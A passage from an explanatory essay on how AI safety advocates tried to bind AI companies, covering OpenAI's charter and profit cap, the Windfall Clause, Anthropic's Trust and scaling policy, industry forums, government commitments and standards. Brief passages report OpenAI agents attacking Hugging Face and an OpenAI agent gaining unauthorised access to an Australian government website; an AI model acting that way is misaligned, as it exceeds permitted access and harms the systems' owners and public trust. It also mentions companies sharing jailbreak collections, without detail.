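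The researchers inside the companies mattered for longer. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success led Google to rush out a chatbot based on a system it had held back since 2021. Other researchers would probably have developed the method eventually, but the people who did were the ones the field most wanted inside the companies.

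Scott Alexander described the resulting alliance in a 2022 essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties. Many AI safety researchers, he wrote, thought the best hope was to delay superintelligent AI until someone knew how to control it, yet they congratulated friends who took jobs advancing it. He then argued against breaking the alliance because pressure might slow the more careful companies and let reckless ones or other countries get ahead. If the field turned hostile, it would also lose friends who could make sure that laboratories took safety seriously.

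Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, disputed those reasons four months later in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought her part of the field had been wrong to show so little interest in slowing AI down. Her complaint points to a drawback of these relationships, which is that people who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid proposals the company would hate.

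Amodei replies that a careful company at the frontier improves the rest, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Almost every time, he says, those companies then become more interested in that practice. OpenAI's promise to match his evaluators fits this account, though its weaker terms show that a practice can be weakened when it is copied. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as one on safety. He considers that a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

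Nobody can measure the net effect, because it depends on how fast Google and others would have moved without OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy didn't back many policy goals because of "sign uncertainty", meaning it couldn't tell whether they would do more good or harm. That uncertainty applied equally to OpenAI, which the foundation itself described as mostly working on advancing the state of the art.

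## Binding companies in advance: charters, profit caps and windfall clauses

Influence built on friendship with a company's leaders depends on who they are and what pressure they are under. Some strategists therefore wanted AI companies to accept formal limits early, while the situations those limits covered still seemed remote. In 2018 nobody knew which company, if any, would build human-level AI or earn a noticeable share of the world's income from it. A company gave up almost nothing at the time by promising to share such profits, or to stop racing when human-level AI was close, and the promise could attract recruits and goodwill immediately.

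A limit set in advance only works if the company cannot remove it once it starts to cost money. By then the owners and staff have the most to gain from removing it, and the company can easily afford the lawyers. Someone who would not share in those gains must therefore hold the right to enforce the limit and be willing to use it.

### The promise to stop competing

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It was concerned that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI said that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a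 better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI would judge whether the rival shared its values and whether the odds had passed 50 per cent. No rival had a right to demand help, and only the OpenAI non-profit's board could insist that the company help. The charter gained some legal weight in 2019, when OpenAI began asking investors and employees to sign agreements that put OpenAI's duty to the charter ahead of their returns. In early 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise among the arrangements meant to give the company good incentives.

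Three years later, the promise was missing from OpenAI's new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That allows for cooperation but does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. OpenAI did not formally repeal the charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles changed, but he gave no reason for leaving out the promise.

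He had hinted at a reason on his personal blog that month. He wrote that AGI had a "ring of power" that made people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. On that view, helping one leading project to finish first would be a mistake. The objection is reasonable, but OpenAI could have raised it in 2018. The company has never announced that a rival met its condition, and the charter did not oblige it to check whether one had.

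### The hundredfold cap

OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power, more than it thought a charity could raise (OpenAI, 2019). In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by its non-profit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the non-profit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

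TechCrunch calculated at the time that an investor who put in $10 million could therefore collect up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $500 million, the investor would keep all of it, but if it earned $3 billion, the non-profit would receive the $2 billion above the cap.

The cap was also meant as a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explained that without a cap on returns, a company might pursue profit without limit and release something catastrophically dangerous. To protect the arrangement, OpenAI let only a minority of the non-profit's directors hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

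However, OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and the terms did change. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post, OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor, and in 2021 Altman said that the multiple was in "single digits". In 2023 the press reported that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which OpenAI did not acknowledge. If that applied to the first investors, their limit would grow from 100 times their investment to about 250 times in five years and more than 1,000 times in 13.

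### The Windfall Clause

GovAI's researchers wanted a similar limit that any AI company could adopt through a binding contract. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reached a large share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Carrick Flynn and Jade Leung were among the co-authors. OpenAI was one of the funders, and the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, worked there by the time the proposal was published.

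They offered this schedule as an illustration. It works like income tax, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its band.

| Annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profits.

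The 1 per cent band was meant to test the mechanism while little money was at stake, and to make it harder for a signatory to claim later that it had never intended to be bound. In 2018 Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached this band; Apple's were only about 0.06 per cent of gross world product. With world output now at roughly $120 trillion, payments would start at profits of $120 billion, and several technology companies earn more than that. A signatory with profits of $200 billion would owe $800 million a year. The trial stage would therefore have begun already, but the Future of Life Institute puts even the most profitable company several hundred billion dollars short of the 20 per cent band.

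A shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), estimated what signing would cost a company. It assumed a 1 per cent chance that the company would owe that $488 billion every year from 2060, discounted the payments at roughly 10 per cent a year, and put the expected cost at about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave about $414 million, adjusted for inflation. At a discount rate of exactly 10 per cent, the expected cost is about $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

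The same calculation shows why companies would agree to the clause only while a windfall seems remote. If a company later sees a 20 per cent chance of the payments starting in ten years, its expected cost rises to about $414 billion, nearly 400 times the earlier figure. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore described the project as time-sensitive.

The legal case for signing would also weaken as a windfall became more likely. American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors knew when they promised it, so directors may promise an enormous sum if they are very unlikely to owe it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The grant looks excessive in hindsight but was reasonable when Facebook made it.

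A company would owe the money to a named distributor, the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered the obvious ways to avoid payment. If a company moved its profits into subsidiaries, the contract could cover those too. It could not lawfully pay everything out in dividends first, because it must allow for its debts. If it sold the AI system to a company that hadn't signed, the price would count as profit. They expected other loopholes to remain.

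Competition was a harder problem, since investors might prefer a company that had not signed a windfall clause. One possible remedy was to donate shares instead of cash, so that new investors could buy preferred shares with a prior claim on the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used a mathematical model of a race to deploy powerful AI, in which companies can move faster by neglecting safety. Giving away part of the profits makes winning less attractive, which reduces the reason to take risks. In the model, companies gained from joining under a wide range of conditions.

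No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause in the six years since the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to start a discussion about the clause and were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted", so the lack of signatories isn't much of a failed prediction. GovAI credited the project with inspiring the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit. The Future of Life Institute has since worked on a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share, but nobody has to pay into it. The closest substitute at Anthropic is its co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their own wealth, which doesn't bind the company or its other shareholders.

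### How OpenAI replaced the cap

OpenAI's profit cap, the nearest thing to a windfall clause in force, ended on 28 October 2025. Altman had argued that May that a cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world of many strong AI companies. A weakness of this argument is that if competition keeps profits ordinary, the cap never takes effect, so removing it is valuable only to investors who think extraordinary profits are still possible.

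OpenAI could not make the change alone. State attorneys general supervise charities, and the OpenAI non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After more than a year of review, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would not object to a revised version.

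Fortune (2025) reported that under the new plan the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It received about 26 per cent of the shares, worth some $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

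Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. If the business paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps, but it receives $130 billion from its 26 per cent of the shares. If the business paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but it receives $2.6 trillion from the shares, before any extra ones. The Foundation does better with shares up to a payout of about $1.35 trillion and worse above that, so it gave up the most in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the cap.

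The attorneys general concentrated on control and safety. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a law firm's summary, adds that Jennings also checked whether the deal treated the non-profit fairly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the main conditions:

- The non-profit can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product.
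- Within a year, at least two members of the non-profit's board must not also sit on the company's board.

The California Attorney General (2025) also signed a memorandum with OpenAI under which the non-profit kept control. The third condition is easy to meet, because it allows most of the people overseeing the company to be its own directors.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the control held by OpenAI's non-profit was "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board had tried to do so in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but the dismissal lasted less than five days. The failure supports Weissman's conclusion, even though the attempt contradicts his reason for it. However, a committee that blocked a product now would have the backing of a state official, which the directors lacked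 in 2023.

OpenAI changed its mission statement much more easily. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had dropped the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

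### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken an understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit working for the public. He also wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. OpenAI's lawyers answered that no such binding agreement existed and that developing advanced AI had required far more money than a charity could raise, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

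The case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. In May a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk, who sued in 2024, claimed he had understood the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier. Musk said he would appeal.

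The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The verdict still exposes a problem with relying on a donor to enforce such promises. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, starting with the profit cap in 2019, and a donor who tolerates an early step may run out of time to sue before the largest one. Musk was also poorly placed to enforce the promises, because he owned a competing AI company and stood to benefit if OpenAI lost.

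### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, tried to give control to people with no financial stake in it. In September 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees hold a special class of shares. The shares pay them nothing but let them elect some of the directors, at first one of five and eventually a majority. Of the first trustees, Jason Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. The Trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024 and added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

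A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard for an experimental arrangement and said that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI safety, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not published the thresholds. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could overrule the trustees.

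The Trust has not been in an open dispute with Anthropic's management, so its strength is unknown. Like OpenAI's board in 2023, directors it elected would also depend on researchers who can resign.

By December 2025 Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for a possible share listing. Going public need not end the Trust, because a listed company can keep a special class of shares, as Google and Facebook did for their founders. A US listing would also answer part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, because the company would have to file its charter publicly. Listing could make the Trust more or less secure. New shareholders may care only about returns, but a large majority is harder to assemble from thousands of scattered shareholders than from a few investment funds.

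### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month as its account of the Trust. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set out the safeguards each level required. If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards were adequate. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trustees.

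Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now hold back dangerous development only while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not passed the laws it had hoped would follow companies' policies. It thought no company could provide the strictest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a powerful state, without outside help.

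Critics answered that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company far ahead gives up little by stopping. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new risk reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but it applied just as much in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already its rivals. The pledge had also been weaker than it sounded, because a 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without similar protections. By 2026 Anthropic had mostly learned how much it would lose by pausing and how little the government would do to make others pause too, but a promise made early is supposed to hold despite such lessons.

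### Enforcement and the cost of amendment

| Device | Who could enforce it | Who could amend it | What amendment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | The non-profit's board | OpenAI | Some press criticism when the new principles left out the promise |
| OpenAI's profit cap | The non-profit's board and state attorneys general | OpenAI and its investors, if the attorneys general did not object | More than a year of review, conditions on control and safety, and about 26% of the shares |
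| Windfall Clause | The distributor of the money, in court | The company and the distributor together | No known signatory |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, Anthropic and some large shareholders | Anthropic with the trustees, or a large majority of shareholders | No known dispute |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trustees | Criticism from safety researchers |

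OpenAI made substantial concessions only to remove its profit cap, the one change that needed the consent of attorneys general. Their power came from ordinary charity law, which was not designed as a check on advanced AI but applied because OpenAI had started as a charity in 2015. The attorneys general had their own priorities, and they defended the non-profit's control but not the cap.

The companies adopted promises they could change on their own and left the Windfall Clause unsigned, even though its expected cost was small in 2020. Evidently, they would not accept a binding limit just because any payment was a distant prospect. A company that expected never to owe the money would have lost almost nothing by signing, so the refusals suggest either that companies thought a windfall more likely than O'Keefe's 1 per cent, or that they valued the freedom to change their minds for its own sake.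 A simpler explanation is that nobody pressed them very hard. The Windfall Clause had a report, a model and a few talks behind it, whereas OpenAI's investors could offer billions of dollars for loosening the cap.

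## Industry bodies and voluntary commitments

A company that limits itself alone can lose ground to rivals that don't, so some strategists wanted developers to take precautions together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, made this argument in detail in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

### Why rivals might cooperate

Drug companies gain from reaching the market first, but regulators, courts and customers punish them for selling dangerous products. Askell and her co-authors thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, accidents may hurt people who never bought it, and regulators would need technical knowledge that is hard to get. If being first is valuable, each developer has a reason to cut safety work and its rivals have a reason to follow. They all end up in about the same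 positions, with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The paper did not claim that this would certainly be true of AI, and it noted research suggesting that late entrants often do better.

An invented example with two companies shows the problem. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

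| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **A cuts corners** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will be careful. Being careful is worth 6p to A, and cutting corners is worth 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p, which is larger for every value of p. Even if A is certain that B will be careful, A gets 7 by cutting corners and only 6 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 3.

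Suppose each company can see early when the other cuts corners, and can respond before it falls far behind. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival then gets only 4, and the rival gets 2 instead of 0. Being careful is worth 2 + 4p to A and cutting corners is worth 3 + p, so A does better by being careful if p is above one-third. In this example, trust helps only after monitoring has changed the payoffs.

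Askell and colleagues recommended joint safety research, more openness to outside scrutiny and rewards for high standards, all within competition law. They expected cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly and harder when the leading companies are nearly level.

A footnote in one paper compares two older industry schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions. According to the same footnote, industries sometimes regulate themselves to avoid government regulation.

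### The Partnership on AI and GPT-2

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Apple joined a few months later, and the Partnership grew to about 100 members, including universities and campaign groups. Baidu, its first Chinese member, joined in 2018 and left in 2020.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It had hoped to influence companies' behaviour, but it found no sign that the Partnership had changed their attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. The Partnership could bring companies and their critics together, but it had no power to make companies act on the criticism.

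It did take up a problem that OpenAI had raised in February 2019, when the company announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Askell and colleagues described this staged release as an experiment and pointed to a similar approach by the developers of Grover, another language model.

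Some researchers called OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, and others complained that they couldn't check the company's results. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had therefore delayed public access to such a model by only about six months.

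After consulting researchers, the Partnership on AI published six recommendations in May 2021. It asked authors to describe the possible harms of their work, research leaders to review those harms earlier, and conferences to consider them when choosing papers. It did not set a rule for when a developer should hold back a model.

Staged release in its original form did not become a norm. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI sold access over the internet and kept the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers that a developer needs to run or modify a model. Companies with closed models still often widen access gradually, which also suits their business. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked within about a week, and Meta made the next version widely available that July. DeepSeek published R1's weights as soon as it announced the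 model. Staged release would be most useful for developers who publish weights, because they cannot recall them afterward, but these developers have largely given it up.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a much smaller body, the Frontier Model Forum. Days earlier, they had promised the White House that they would establish or join a forum for shared safety standards, which probably explains the timing. A group of direct competitors could also discuss weapons-related capabilities and security flaws that none of them would want to describe to 100 organisations.

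Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six members. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the same six, each with one executive on the board. A member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute to the Forum's work. xAI and all the Chinese developers were not members, nor were the civil-society groups that had seats in the Partnership on AI.

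The Forum has published guidance on testing models, setting danger thresholds and using outside assessors. It also helped to create a $12 million AI Safety Fund with money from companies and philanthropists. One grant supported SecureBio's 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The Forum's own revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, about as much as OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025.

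The Frontier Model Forum's most direct contribution to cooperation is a March 2025 agreement that lets members share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and used what they learned to improve their systems. The Forum gave no figures or cases, so outsiders can't judge how much this helped. It planned a trial with companies outside the group.

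Sharing information among companies does not ensure that governments or victims hear about an accident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, argued that sharing and reporting need different arrangements.

By September, three of its founders wanted a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body was modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI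 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The lack of government oversight is an important difference from FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, and from the nuclear scheme that Askell and colleagues admired.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the new authority would support testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its founders did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes create one only to respond to public concern.

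Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could agree on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Musk proposed that rival laboratories test each other's models before release, which would be closer to the monitoring in the two-company example than anything the Forum has done.

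### What companies promised governments

AI companies have made three main sets of promises, none of which carries a legal penalty.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul summit, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Main promises | Test for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, share information about risks, label AI-made images and sound | Publish a safety framework with danger thresholds, and stop if risks cannot be kept below them | Set up internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee to oversee both |
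| Outside checks | Independent experts help to test major releases | Consider outside evaluations where appropriate | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Publication | Models' abilities, limits and safety tests | The framework | None required by the four layers of control |

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 did not cover any product then on sale. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released. Eight more companies signed a slightly different version in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

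The Seoul promises were more demanding and also covered developers outside the United States, including Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each company was to publish its safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. The signatories had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether it was a breach.

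The wording of the Seoul commitments left room for dispute over whether a company had kept them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Google had labelled the March release "experimental", and the companies that made the commitments had not agreed on whether such a release needed a report.

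Trump signed the 2026 accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, were not among the six. Under the accord, companies must watch for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and ensure that their models don't hack other systems. Each company's internal team and outside auditor report to a committee of the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing.

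Outside audits are an improvement on 2023, when companies largely described their own work. But each audit report goes only to the audited company's board, so the accord does little to reassure a careful company that its competitors are careful too. Basu (2026) summed up the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

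Wang and colleagues tested whether the 16 signatories of the 2023 list could show that they had kept its eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

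The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The Forum's six members averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The Forum admits only large developers with a record of safety work, so this gap doesn't show that membership improved their conduct. Membership also helped companies earn one of the 30 points, for sharing information on risks, but that explains little of the gap.

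Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-made images and sound, but that score means very little, since half of them passed because they made no models that produce such content. They averaged 35 per cent on testing for dangers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed risk.

Companies' average score was lowest for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give this average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because they list Palantir among the companies scoring zero but give it full marks in the detailed results. Both figures are low, although a company may have good reasons not to publish its security arrangements.

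An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, a year after the first promises, relied on replies to a journalist from six of the first seven signatories. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

Both studies measure what companies disclose better than what they do. Signatories had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, so a score of zero may mean that a company published nothing rather than that it broke its promise. Companies may also have earned points for things they would have done anyway, and neither study compares them with similar companies that made no promises. The total scores also don't show whether a company kept the promises that matter most. OpenAI, for example, earned the highest score for a period in which it dissolved its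 superalignment team.

### Whether promises led to laws or delayed them

The case that promises led to laws is strongest for safety frameworks. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily, the Seoul signatories promised more of them, and lawmakers in California and elsewhere later required some developers to publish them. The 2023 promises were also meant to last only until regulations covered the same subjects. Legislators had working examples to copy, and companies found it harder to call a duty impossible after publicly accepting it. Such a law changes little at a company that already complies, but it stops that company from quietly withdrawing its promise and binds developers that never made one.

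In 2023, Biden issued his executive order three months after the first companies signed voluntary commitments, and the order turned part of their promise to share information into a legal duty. This does not fit well with the possible objection that such promises let a government claim progress without passing a law. When Trump revoked the order, the commitments formally remained, but by then no official was pressing companies to honour them.

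The events of 2026 fit the criticism better. According to 李, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly objected. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Opposition from other companies had therefore stopped the plan before the accord existed, but the accord gave Trump an alternative to offer less than three weeks after OpenAI asked for mandatory rules. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but sets no date for deciding.

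Australia decided to legislate after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health-statistics website in June. The prime minister made the breach public on 23 September, and his government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November the government announced plans for a law, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes. Frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation, both of which companies had already promised in some form. They would also have to report incidents quickly to the government. Developers that failed to comply with the law would face significant penalties. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover or when it would begin.

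## Technical standards

AI companies wrote most of their voluntary safety promises themselves and judged whether they had kept them. Technical standards offered another way to get rival companies to take the same precautions, because a committee agrees on the text and an outside auditor can check whether a company follows it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* describes standards as a very flexible tool, ranging from common definitions to detailed specifications. Examples include the dimensions of a shipping container and ISO 9001, which sets out how a company should manage the quality of its work. Two of the main international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), work through national members, which send experts to their committees. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC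 work in much the same way. The committees decide by consensus, which need not be unanimous.

Following a standard is voluntary until someone with power over a company refers to it. This can happen in several ways:

- A law can require companies to follow a standard, or treat those that do as having met a legal duty.
- World Trade Organization (WTO) rules tell governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.
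- Government departments and large companies can write standards into their contracts with suppliers.
- Following a recognised standard can help a company to defend itself in court and lower its insurance premiums.

### Cihon's proposal

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Cihon, a research affiliate of GovAI, argued that existing standards bodies could make advanced AI safer by spreading safety practices between competing countries, without anyone having to create a new institution. These bodies already knew how to settle technical disputes, and their standards were widely used. In 2017, companies in 159 countries held certificates for ISO's main information-security standard. If laboratories publicly committed to a standard, each would also learn something about how the others worked, without any of them revealing their research.

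Cihon distinguished standards that companies follow out of self-interest from standards that need enforcement. A phone maker follows the Wi-Fi standard because it would lose customers otherwise. But a factory can save money by ignoring a pollution standard while its neighbours suffer the pollution, so somebody has to audit it or reward it for complying. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, showed that companies would sometimes pay to be certified against a standard of this second kind. They held more than 360,000 certificates in 2017, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. But Cihon also pointed out that ISO 14001 had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

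In "Standards for AI Governance" (2019), Peter Cihon asked laboratories to learn how standards bodies work and researchers to join the national committees that feed into ISO and IEC. At the time, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee, and none sat on the British one. He suggested that the Partnership on AI become a liaison, which would let it propose standards and comment on drafts. Developers could also write a standard themselves and later hand it over to a standards body, as Adobe did with the PDF file format.

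He sketched two standards of his own. The first would define high-risk research projects, list precautions for each level of risk and eventually require outside certification, perhaps backed by real-time monitoring of large-scale computing. The second would set one worldwide way to measure the capabilities of AI systems, so that governments could refer to the results in an agreement.

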